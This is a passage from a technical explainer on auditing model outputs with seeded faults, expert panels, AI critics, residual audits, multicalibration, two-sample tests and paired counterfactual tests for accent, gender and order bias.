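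For example, if raters catch 20 of 50 seeded faults and also find 12 natural ones, their catch rate is 40%, so the outputs contain an estimated 12/0.4 = 30 natural faults, of which the raters missed 18. With only 50 seeded faults, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 28% to 54%, so the total number of natural faults could be from about 22 to 44, before allowing for chance variation in the number of natural faults found.

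The test also needs outputs without seeded faults, because a rater who rejects everything would catch every fault. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers. It gives each system a clean copy of every paper and three copies with about four inserted errors each. The errors have three levels of severity, and spreading them over three copies keeps each copy closer to a typical paper.

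The catch rate depends on the severity of the error. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked twelve people with teaching experience to review the scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos on a five-point scale. The researchers had changed some scores by two points or more, and 26 of these planted errors remained in the analysis after screening. The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. An auditor who seeds only large errors will therefore overestimate how well raters detect small ones.

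Detection also depends on the kind of fault. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In each of the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

Seeded faults may be easier to find than natural ones because someone inserts them into otherwise consistent text. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed 42 computer-chip designs. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had made while writing the designs, but only 9 of 504 artificial bugs in the same designs. An artificial bug often changes a single symbol, such as a plus to a minus, while a natural bug is part of code that a model generated to look right. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every AI reviewer of scientific papers also did worse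 on real mistakes than on inserted contradictions. Human readers judged that 34% of a sample of those contradictions did not fit the surrounding text.

These two comparisons used AI reviewers. Seeded faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and check that an AI reviewer sometimes missed each one. People found these bugs harder to spot than a set of natural ones, but that set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught.

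If raters catch 20% of natural faults rather than 40%, the 12 they found imply a total of 60 rather than 30. An auditor should therefore base the seeded faults on the kinds that experts have found in the model's real outputs, and treat the estimate as a minimum if the seeded faults are likely to be easier to catch.

### Careful experts when there is no answer key

Many outputs, such as translations and long answers to open questions, have no single correct version. The closest substitute for a correct answer is often a panel of experts who mark individual errors without a time limit. Machine translation researchers use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error and record its type and severity. The researchers compute a score from these marks rather than asking the translators for an overall impression.

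*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared this scheme with crowd ratings of systems from a 2020 translation competition. The crowd ratings correlated weakly with the experts' scores and ranked the systems quite differently. Many automatic metrics agreed with the experts better than the crowd did. Only detailed error marking by professionals showed a large gap between human and machine translations. Professionals who used simpler rating methods did not find this gap, so the raters' expertise and the rating method both mattered.

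Experts also disagree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between MQM annotators of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which is better than with other rating methods but far from perfect. Two or three annotators mark each segment, and researchers average their scores. As with ordinary raters, averaging does not remove shared mistakes. If 5% of all outputs are wrong but every expert passes them, and the experts make no opposite errors, the corrected rate will be five points too high, and the confidence interval will not reflect this.

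Careful marking is slow. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), professional translators took a median of 14 minutes per segment to mark errors in English–Russian translations, compared with about 68 seconds in a recent competition. At these speeds, three experts would need 140 hours in total to each check the same 200 segments, while one quick rating for each of 10,000 segments would take about 190 hours. Having three experts each check all 10,000 would take 7,000 hours.

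### Constructed inputs and consistency checks

An auditor can sometimes create an answer key by constructing the input. For example, the auditor invents several companies, writes their accounts and asks an assistant to summarise them. The auditor knows every figure and can count how often the summaries overstate or understate profits. The assistant cannot have memorised the answers, but the invented accounts have to be as long and untidy as real ones for the result to apply to real accounts.

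Consistency checks can find errors without an answer key. The auditor asks two questions whose answers constrain each other, such as whether one event happened before another and whether it happened after. If the assistant answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. If the answers contradict each other in 12% of pairs, at least 6% of all answers are wrong. The true error rate may be much higher, because two wrong answers can be consistent.

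*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) combines the two ideas to find errors in databases of material properties that software had extracted from scientific papers. The researchers built an artificial literature in which they knew every error, then compared different reports of the same material. This comparison caught 58% of the errors, and 98% of the values it flagged were wrong. It could not find errors for materials with only one or two reports, and just over half of the materials had only one. Adding other checks raised the share of errors caught to 81%, but lowered the share of flagged values that were wrong to 85%.

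A bias that affects related inputs equally will pass a consistency check. A model that overestimates everyone's age by two years will give the same wrong answer for a photograph and its mirror image. Consistency checks are therefore better at finding unstable errors than constant ones, and an auditor still needs some trusted labels to detect a constant error.

### Raters with AI critics

An AI critic is a model that points out possible faults in another model's output. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran one on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the criticism available, and in 24% of these cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without a critic, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two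 figures are not directly comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in the first test, but they suggest that it found faults a second ordinary rating would have missed.

The critic also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial faults than human reviewers did. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone, but more than people working without it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help make raters more accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers that careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. Crowd workers without help were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the workers.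 Using the majority vote for those sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Search results with quoted evidence worked best, raising individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker judged correctly without reducing it on the others (64.0% compared with 61.5%). When workers also received the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences it judged correctly, but did significantly worse than workers without help on those it judged wrongly. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when workers received only the evidence and their answers were combined by majority vote.

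In a later round, the workers had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence reduced it. An auditor who uses assisted raters should therefore compare them with an unassisted group and repeat the comparison as the raters gain experience.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. On the questions where an AI model was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% of the time when they saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The model alone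 scored 37.7%, so people gained mostly by adopting its correct answers.

Dong and colleagues' twelve reviewers also became more accurate with help. On scores that the researchers had not altered, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Every reviewer had first rated the videos alone, and no group rated them twice without help, so practice may explain part of the gain. Noticing an error did not always lead reviewers to change their own ratings, which they did in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error.

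Critics themselves need testing against known answers. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that judging a code reviewer by usefulness ratings alone could be badly misleading. Of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, 78.0% were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of known defects. False alarms can matter as much as missed defects. The models in *RTLReviewBench* found most of the bugs but rejected about 22% of the correct designs. If 2% of 10,000 outputs are faulty, a critic with those error rates will flag about 2,350 outputs, and only 8% of those will be faulty.

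*To Err Is Human* (2025) measures both kinds of error for an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers. It estimates misses from 90 mistakes inserted into 15 papers, and false alarms from human checks of 316 of the system's reports on 60 unaltered papers. An auditor can collect the large set of cheap ratings from raters assisted by such a critic, as from unassisted ones. But the experts who provide the trusted labels should first judge each output without the critic, because an error copied from the critic will appear in both sets, and the correction will not remove it.

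## Training a second model to find the errors

Trusted labels can correct an average rating, but the correction is a single number for all outputs, so it does not show where the errors are. An auditor can check any group they suspect. To find groups that nobody has thought of, they can train a second model to predict the errors from the inputs. This can work when the errors in an identifiable part of the inputs go in the same direction, because the inputs then help predict them.

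### The residual audit

A residual is another name for a signed error, and a residual audit looks for a pattern in the residuals:

1. The auditor collects inputs with a reference or a trusted label, runs the learned predictor on them and computes the signed error of each output.
2. They divide these cases at random into two halves.
3. On the first half, they train an audit model to predict the signed error from the input.
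4. They run the finished audit model on the second half and check whether its predictions match the actual errors there.
5. They sort the second half by predicted error, look at what the cases at each end have in common, and compute the mean signed error of each group they find.

If the errors are pure scatter, nothing in the input predicts them. The audit model may still fit the first half by memorising it, but its predictions for the second half will be worthless. By contrast, model B, the invented age estimator, made opposite errors for women and men that cancelled out. A decision tree trained on many of these errors would split the photographs by sex, or by something correlated with it such as hair length, and predict an error of about −2.5 years on one branch and +2.5 on the other.

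An audit model trained on the size of the errors, without their sign, would mostly find difficult inputs, such as blurred photographs, where the estimator makes large errors in both directions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses a signed measure for a similar reason. The absolute differences used in earlier audits did not show the direction of a disparity.

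The same procedure can find the kinds of output that raters approve too readily if the auditor replaces the model's error with the rater's verdict minus the trusted label. This requires more labels than correcting an average does. If 200 trusted labels are split in half, each half would contain only about five cases from a group that makes up 5% of the outputs.

*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) tested a residual audit on a program that classifies faces as male or female. On one set of photographs, the program's error rate was 5.4% overall, 23.1% for women and 0.7% for men. The audit model received a compressed description of each image and no labels for race. Gender was easier to find because the residuals were calculated from the correct answer, which was the person's gender.

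On a second, more balanced set, the images with the strongest predicted errors were of women, both Black and white. The researchers corrected the program for that pattern and trained a new audit model on the errors that remained. The images with the strongest predicted errors were now all of dark-skinned women. The original program had misclassified 39.8% of the dark-skinned women in the test set (about 90 people) and none of the light-skinned men.

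After five rounds of correction, the error rate for dark-skinned women was 12.5%. On the first set, the correction roughly halved the error rate for women but raised the rate for men from 0.7% to 3.2%, so an auditor should recheck the groups that had no problem before.

An audit model can only find groups that its features distinguish. Kim and colleagues took their compressed descriptions from a network trained to reproduce images. When they used the gender classifier's own internal features instead, the error rate among dark-skinned women after correction was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on which layer the features came from. A network trained only to tell men from women may discard some of the information about skin colour that the audit needs.

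### Multiaccuracy

The audit has a precise goal, which Kim and colleagues call multiaccuracy. Let C be a class of group functions, each of which gives 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A predictor f is multiaccurate if, for every c in C,

mean of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α

where y is the truth, α is a small tolerance and the mean runs over all inputs. The class also contains the negative of each function, so that the condition limits errors in both directions.

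Suppose a group makes up 5% of the inputs, and the predictor's outputs, which range from 0 to 1, are 0.2 too high on average for that group. The predictor is unbiased for everyone else, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the auditor has 2,000 test cases.

| | Cases | Mean error | Standard error | Mean error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 1.1 |
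| The group | 100 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5.0 |

The overall bias is well within the range of chance, while the bias in the group is unmistakable to anyone who looks there.

The left side of the condition equals the group's share of the inputs times its bias, here 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A tolerance of α = 0.02 would allow this group a bias of up to 0.4, so an auditor has to choose α based on the smallest group they want to protect.

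Whether a model passes the audit also depends on the class C. Including every possible group would require knowing the right answer for every input, so in practice C consists of the groups that the audit model can learn to identify, such as those that a decision tree with at most five levels can define. A more powerful audit model might find an error that a simpler one missed, but it is also more likely to fit noise in the first half of the data.

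### Multicalibration

Errors can still cancel within a group. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 30% chance of repayment for half the people in a neighbourhood and 70% for the other half, but 50% of both halves repay. The errors of −0.2 and +0.2 average to zero, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy for the neighbourhood.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stricter condition called multicalibration. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the event happens in about 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30%. Multicalibration requires this at every predicted value within every group in C. The lender's model fails this condition because half of the people it rated at 30% repaid.

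Their paper also explains why the choice of groups matters. A lender could give everyone in a poor neighbourhood the same low score, equal to the average repayment rate there. Those scores are calibrated for the neighbourhood as a whole, but they underrate the residents who would reliably repay. Multicalibration protects those residents only if some function in C can identify them from the available data.

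Listing the groups is often the hard part. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that only requires engineers to name the features to search, such as age and country. In each round, a set of small decision trees is trained to correct the model's predictions, with those features and the current prediction as inputs. Including the prediction lets the trees find errors that occur only at certain predicted values. Training stops when another round would make predictions worse on separate validation data. If the first round would do so, the model is left unchanged.

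The method improved log loss, a measure of the quality of predicted probabilities, in 88.7% of more than 120 models on one of Meta's internal platforms. Most of these models therefore probably had errors that their inputs could predict, although some of the gain may have come from correcting errors common to all users. Tax and colleagues also distinguish the size of a calibration error from the evidence for it. An error of 0.05 could be 20 times the random variation expected in a large dataset but only twice the variation expected in a small one, where the error may be due to chance.

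### A thousand candidate groups

At the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, an auditor who tests 1,000 groups should expect about 50 false alarms from an unbiased model. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 4.1 standard errors. The group in the example, with an expected value of 5 standard errors, would exceed that threshold about 83% of the time.

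The stricter threshold requires more data. To detect a bias of 0.2 with 80% power, an auditor needs about 31 members of a group if it is the only group tested, and about 96 if it is one of a thousand. If the group makes up 1% of the inputs, the auditor needs about 9,600 cases to get 96 members.

This correction works for groups listed in advance. An audit model can form too many groups to list, so the auditor uses half of the data to find a few candidates and the other half to test them. If the 2,000 cases in the example were split this way, the test half would contain 50 members of the group, and their bias would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. That is enough evidence if the auditor tests a single candidate, but not if the auditor tests a thousand.

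Auditors who can accept a few false alarms often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k groups. If 20 of 1,000 groups have p-values of 0.001 or less, the procedure flags at least those 20, although 0.001 corresponds to only 3.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce about one p-value that small among 1,000 groups, or 5% of the 20. The standard guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, so it may not apply when groups overlap heavily.

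With enough data, even a trivial bias becomes statistically significant. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) therefore flags a group only when the evidence shows that its disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance, for example a false positive rate more than five percentage points too high. In the example above, a tolerance of 0.1 would reduce the group's result from 5 standard errors to 2.5. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) extends the idea to an acceptable range, so an audit can flag groups above or below it. The choice of test matters more when errors are skewed, as they often are when a model is usually right but sometimes badly wrong. In simulations with 26 groups, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) found that its method's advantage over the ordinary t-test in detecting biased groups was larger when the data were skewed.

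Small groups pose the opposite problem, since a test can easily miss a large bias in them. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing models that predict patients' risks, therefore marks groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. Adding cases from the majority barely helps. In the example, comparing the group's 100 members with 1,900 other people gives a standard error of 0.041, and comparing them with a million would only reduce it to 0.040. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan for groups of unequal size before collecting the data.

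### Four million job applications

The largest example of a disparity hidden by an average comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applicants had played online games designed by the company pymetrics, whose models then recommended or rejected them for each position.

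United States guidelines speak of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Over all applications together, the models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white ones, which is well above the limit. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found no problem in the combined data. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately:

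| Applicants | Recommended, all positions combined | Positions with adverse impact | The same after Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The affected positions were popular, so they received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Grouping the positions into broad occupations hid the problem again almost everywhere. Correcting for multiple testing removed about two-fifths of the flagged positions for Black applicants and nearly all of them for Hispanic applicants.

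The true number may be higher. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, and only 772 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants.

A difference in selection rates does not establish a difference in errors. A residual audit would need data on how well each applicant would have done the job, which nobody observes for people who were never hired. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Their results show which models deserve closer examination. They also show that an auditor has to look at individual positions to find those models.

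### Clusters of errors

In the hiring study, the researchers knew which groups to compare. Photographs and text may have no group labels, so slice discovery algorithms look for groups automatically. They convert each image to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and then form clusters of similar images that the model often gets wrong. A person then describes what the images in each cluster have in common, such as "stop signs in snow".

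In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are correct. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its errors. Fifteen computer science students each described 12 clusters, some of which were random samples of errors. The researchers collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs for the test.

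| Source of the cluster | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than randomly chosen errors. Even with its clusters, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a developer who acted on a wrong one would have collected the wrong data.

Clusters whose images mostly fitted one description were no more likely to reveal a real weakness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' clusters. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select errors. If a model recognises 90% of giraffes behind fences, an algorithm can still group the 10% that the model misses into a convincing cluster. People also interpreted the same cluster differently. The three students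 who viewed each cluster gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of clusters and three different descriptions for 30%.

The students were not experts on the images, and specialists might do better with medical scans. A cluster provides only a hypothesis. To test it, the auditor needs a fresh sample of all cases that fit the description, including those the model got right.

### Shortcuts in the training data

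An auditor can also look for likely errors before anyone trains a model. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. If one hospital treats most of the cancer patients and its scanner leaves a mark on every image, a model can learn to detect the mark instead of the cancer. Test images from the same hospitals will not reveal the problem, because the mark predicts cancer in those images too.

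*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that ranks the recorded attributes of a dataset by two measures. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the correct answer, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or text. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high, since a model cannot exploit an attribute it cannot detect.

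The researchers applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

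The year and the image size ranked above every attribute of the patient. Both probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The researchers had resized all images to the same dimensions before the audit, but a model could still infer the original size from other traces. An audit restricted to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three top-ranked attributes.

To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis. They trained models on these images, then tested them on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark predicted the diagnosis in training as well as the real attributes did, the area under the ROC curve fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and always misleading in the test.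 The experiment does not establish that models trained on the real images use the year or the image size.

*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method using hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified nearly imperceptible artifacts that biased the models. But both versions rank only attributes recorded in the metadata, so they will miss a mark that nobody recorded. The ranking also cannot separate shortcuts from legitimate evidence, such as a patient's age, which may help a doctor judge a lesion. An expert therefore has to decide which high-ranking attributes a model should ignore.

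### When no item has a known answer

Sometimes the auditor has no correct answer for any output but has real examples, such as clean recordings of other speakers. They can run a classifier two-sample test, which checks whether a classifier can tell the model's outputs from real data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The auditor mixes equal numbers of real examples and outputs, labels each by its source, and splits the mixture into two parts. The auditor then trains a classifier on the first part and measures its accuracy on the second.

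If the two sources have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance. Its accuracy on n test items is then approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. The same test can compare other pairs of sources, such as a model and its fine-tuned version.

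If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the chance of detecting the difference is approximately

power = Φ[(ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)]

| True accuracy of the classifier | 100 test items | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 11% | 35% | 99% |
| 54% | 20% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A more flexible classifier can learn subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer items for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small datasets for this reason. It also states that counting right and wrong answers makes the test less powerful. The classifier's numerical scores preserve more information, and an auditor can inspect the outputs with the most extreme scores to see how they differ from real data.

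Classifiers can be far more sensitive than people. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested classifiers on pictures of bedrooms and faces from many image generators. Those that worked directly on the pixels could almost always tell generated pictures from real ones, however good the pictures looked, because every generator left a faint checkerboard pattern.

Experts can fail the same kind of test when the images are convincing. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn standard MRI scans of pituitary tumours into a more specialised type of scan. Two neuroradiologists, with 10 and 12 years of experience, judged whether each of 150 images was real or synthetic. Half were synthetic, and the neuroradiologists were right 48.7% and 52.0% of the time.

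Both radiologists called most images real. They recognised 17% and 20% of the synthetic images and mistook 20% and 16% of the real ones for synthetic, which gives d′ values of about −0.1 and 0.15. Their scores were therefore low both because they could barely tell synthetic images from real ones and because they were reluctant to call an image synthetic. But each accuracy score has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the second radiologist's true accuracy could be as high as 60%. The scans also came from a different generator than the bedrooms and faces, and might be harder for a classifier to tell from real images.

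### What a successful or failed classifier means

A detectable difference may be harmless. The classifier could recognize images from good and bad generators alike by their checkerboard pattern, so the test could not rank the generators. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore repeated the test with features from a network trained on natural photographs, which made the classifier rely on the content of the pictures. The test then produced different scores for different generators.

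Detectors of fake voices have the same weakness. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, review studies in which genuine and fake recordings contained different amounts of silence, and detectors learned to use the silence. An auditor should therefore give both sets the same file format, loudness and pauses before running a two-sample test. Sahidullah and colleagues also propose a way to measure the effect of such features, by fitting

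score = μ + d × class + β × nuisance feature + random effects + remaining error

where the class is 1 for one source and 0 for the other, and the nuisance feature might be the level of background noise. If β is large and d is close to zero, the classifier mainly responds to the noise. The auditor still has to decide whether any remaining difference matters, for instance by giving people a task that depends on it.

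A classifier's failure to distinguish the model's outputs from real examples proves even less, because it may have had too few examples or the wrong features. The network that ignored checkerboard patterns would have missed them even if they had been the fault that mattered. The real examples can also have flaws, and the classifier will not detect outputs that share them.

The test also doesn't check whether each output matches its own input, because it only compares the outputs as a group with the real examples as a group. A program that ignored the scanner and returned a random real scan of someone else would pass. The auditor can fix this by giving the classifier each input together with its output, but then each real example must also be paired with its own input. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) does this for models that predict probabilities.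 It compares cases that have their real labels with the same kind of cases given labels sampled from the model's predicted probabilities, and counts a difference only if it exceeds a tolerance set beforehand. The method needs only one real label per case, even though the true probabilities are unknown.

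## Changing one attribute and holding the rest fixed

An audit model can search existing data for groups that nobody has thought of. An auditor who already suspects that a particular attribute matters, such as a speaker's accent, can instead create two inputs that differ only in that attribute, run the model on both and measure the difference between the outputs. This paired test, or counterfactual test, estimates what the output would have been if the attribute had been different.

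The method comes from research on people. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers job applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, then compare the replies. ASU News' *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (2026) describes a similar experiment with speech. Listeners rated a speaker as less warm and friendly when the speaker gave the same talk in a Persian accent rather than an American one, but this did not feel like bias to them.

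A paired test checks consistency, so it requires no trusted labels, but it misses any error that affects both versions equally. When the two scores differ, the test also does not show which one is wrong.

Comparing real people from two groups gives much weaker evidence. In *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025), language models scored interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers and gave the Indian transcripts consistently lower scores. But the two groups gave different answers, so this comparison alone cannot separate bias from differences in content.

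### Small differences between plausible scores

Suppose that a model scores recorded job interviews from 1 to 7, and an auditor produces five scripts in two accents. The scores are invented:

| Script | Accent A | Accent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 5.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 4.7 | −0.4 |

A rater who hears script 4 in accent B has no reason to object to a score of 6.1, because every score in the table is plausible and scores vary far more between scripts than between accents. If the auditor ignored the pairing and compared the two column averages, the gap of 0.3 points would be only half a standard error. The five paired differences also average 0.3, but that average is almost seven standard errors from zero.

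Pairing helps because the quality of the script affects both scores and cancels in the subtraction. If the scores for each version have variance σ² and the two scores in a pair have correlation ρ, then

variance of the difference = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With separate scripts for each accent, ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ². At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.2σ², so the auditor needs only a tenth as many scripts for the same precision. For a true difference of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 1 point, the approximate numbers for 80% power at the 5% level are:

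| Correlation, ρ | Variance of the difference | Outputs needed per accent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate scripts) | 2.0 | 392 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 39 |

Many models answer the same input differently each time, and this randomness lowers ρ. The auditor can reduce it by running each version several times and averaging the scores. Extra runs can't replace extra scripts, however, because the attribute may matter in some situations and not in others.

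### The same words in five accents

In 2026, Yulia Tsvetkov and colleagues at the University of Washington ran a paired test on four audio models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Audio 1.5 and Qwen 3 Omni. Qazinform's *AI models rank English accents differently, raising fairness concerns* reports that the models rated identical content in American, British, Chinese, Indian and Nigerian accents, scoring both delivery and content on a seven-point scale. The settings were job interviews, conference presentations and tests of spoken English.

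American and British speakers scored highest, Indian speakers scored in the middle, and Chinese and Nigerian speakers generally scored lowest. Accents that were acoustically further from American English tended to score lower.

An accent that really made a speaker harder to follow could justify a lower score for delivery, but not for content, because the words are the same. The models could transcribe the accented speech accurately, so misheard words are unlikely to be the main reason for the lower scores. Even so, the models' written explanations described some Chinese and Nigerian speakers as difficult to understand.

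Most of this evidence came from synthetic voices, so the researchers repeated the test with recordings of 52 people from the five countries and found larger gaps between accents. Speech synthesis therefore probably did not create the whole effect, but real speakers also differ in pace, confidence and recording conditions, which could have widened the gaps.

Fifty-two people is about ten per accent. If speakers with the same accent varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two accents would have a standard error of about 0.22 points, however many sentences each person recorded. The synthetic test has better control over what changes between versions, and the human test is closer to real use, so the two together are more convincing than either alone.

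When the correct output is known, a paired test can also show which version is wrong. Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026), in *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio*, tested speech recognisers that use video of the speaker as well as sound. They combined the same audio with different faces and compared the transcripts with the words spoken. Word error rates differed by up to 4.05 percentage points between groups defined by gender, ethnicity or both. Someone reading one of these transcripts would see a few wrong words but have no reason to suspect that the face in the video had caused them.

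### The order of the candidates

A paired test can give a wrong answer if something else changes along with the attribute. David Rozado's experiments for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, are an example. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between two people based on documents such as application letters or medical reports. Being chosen benefited the person in 12 scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and harmed them in another 12, such as a layoff or an eviction.

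The two documents in a pair had different contents, so each model made every choice twice, with the gender labels exchanged the second time. A better document therefore helped the woman once and the man once. In the favourable scenarios, the 20 models together made 23,983 valid choices:

| Candidate | Share of choices | Effect size (Cohen's h) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 57.2% | 0.29 |
| Woman, with a name and a gender field | 56.4% | 0.26 |
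| Woman, with a name only | 54.1% | 0.16 |

Order mattered slightly more than gender and far more than ethnicity. In the ethnicity experiment, the models chose white candidates slightly less often (a Cramér's V of 0.035, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). When being chosen was bad for the person, the models picked men 51.3% of the time, and order had little or no effect.

The first two rows of the table imply that the models chose women 63.6% of the time when the woman came first and 49.2% of the time when she came second. An auditor who always listed the man first would have found almost no bias, while one who always listed the woman first would have found about twice the real bias.

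Exchanging the labels removes this problem for gender, because the woman comes first in one run and second in the other. In Rozado's example, however, the documents stay in place. An auditor could separate the effect of order from document quality by exchanging the documents too, which takes four runs per pair. With hundreds of document pairs, chance differences in quality should mostly average out, so they probably do not explain the order effect. The significance tests treat all the choices as independent even though the models judged the same documents repeatedly, so the extremely small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. Language models wrote all the documents, which may lack cues found in real applications.

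Studies of hiring disagree even on the direction of the bias. University of Washington researchers found in 2024 that three language models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, altered application materials and found moderate disparities in the opposite direction, with models slightly favouring women and non-white candidates. They suspect that later training meant to correct bias caused this. The studies used different models and tasks, so an auditor cannot assume that a result for one model will hold for another, or even for the same model with a different prompt.

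### Biases missing from the stated reasons

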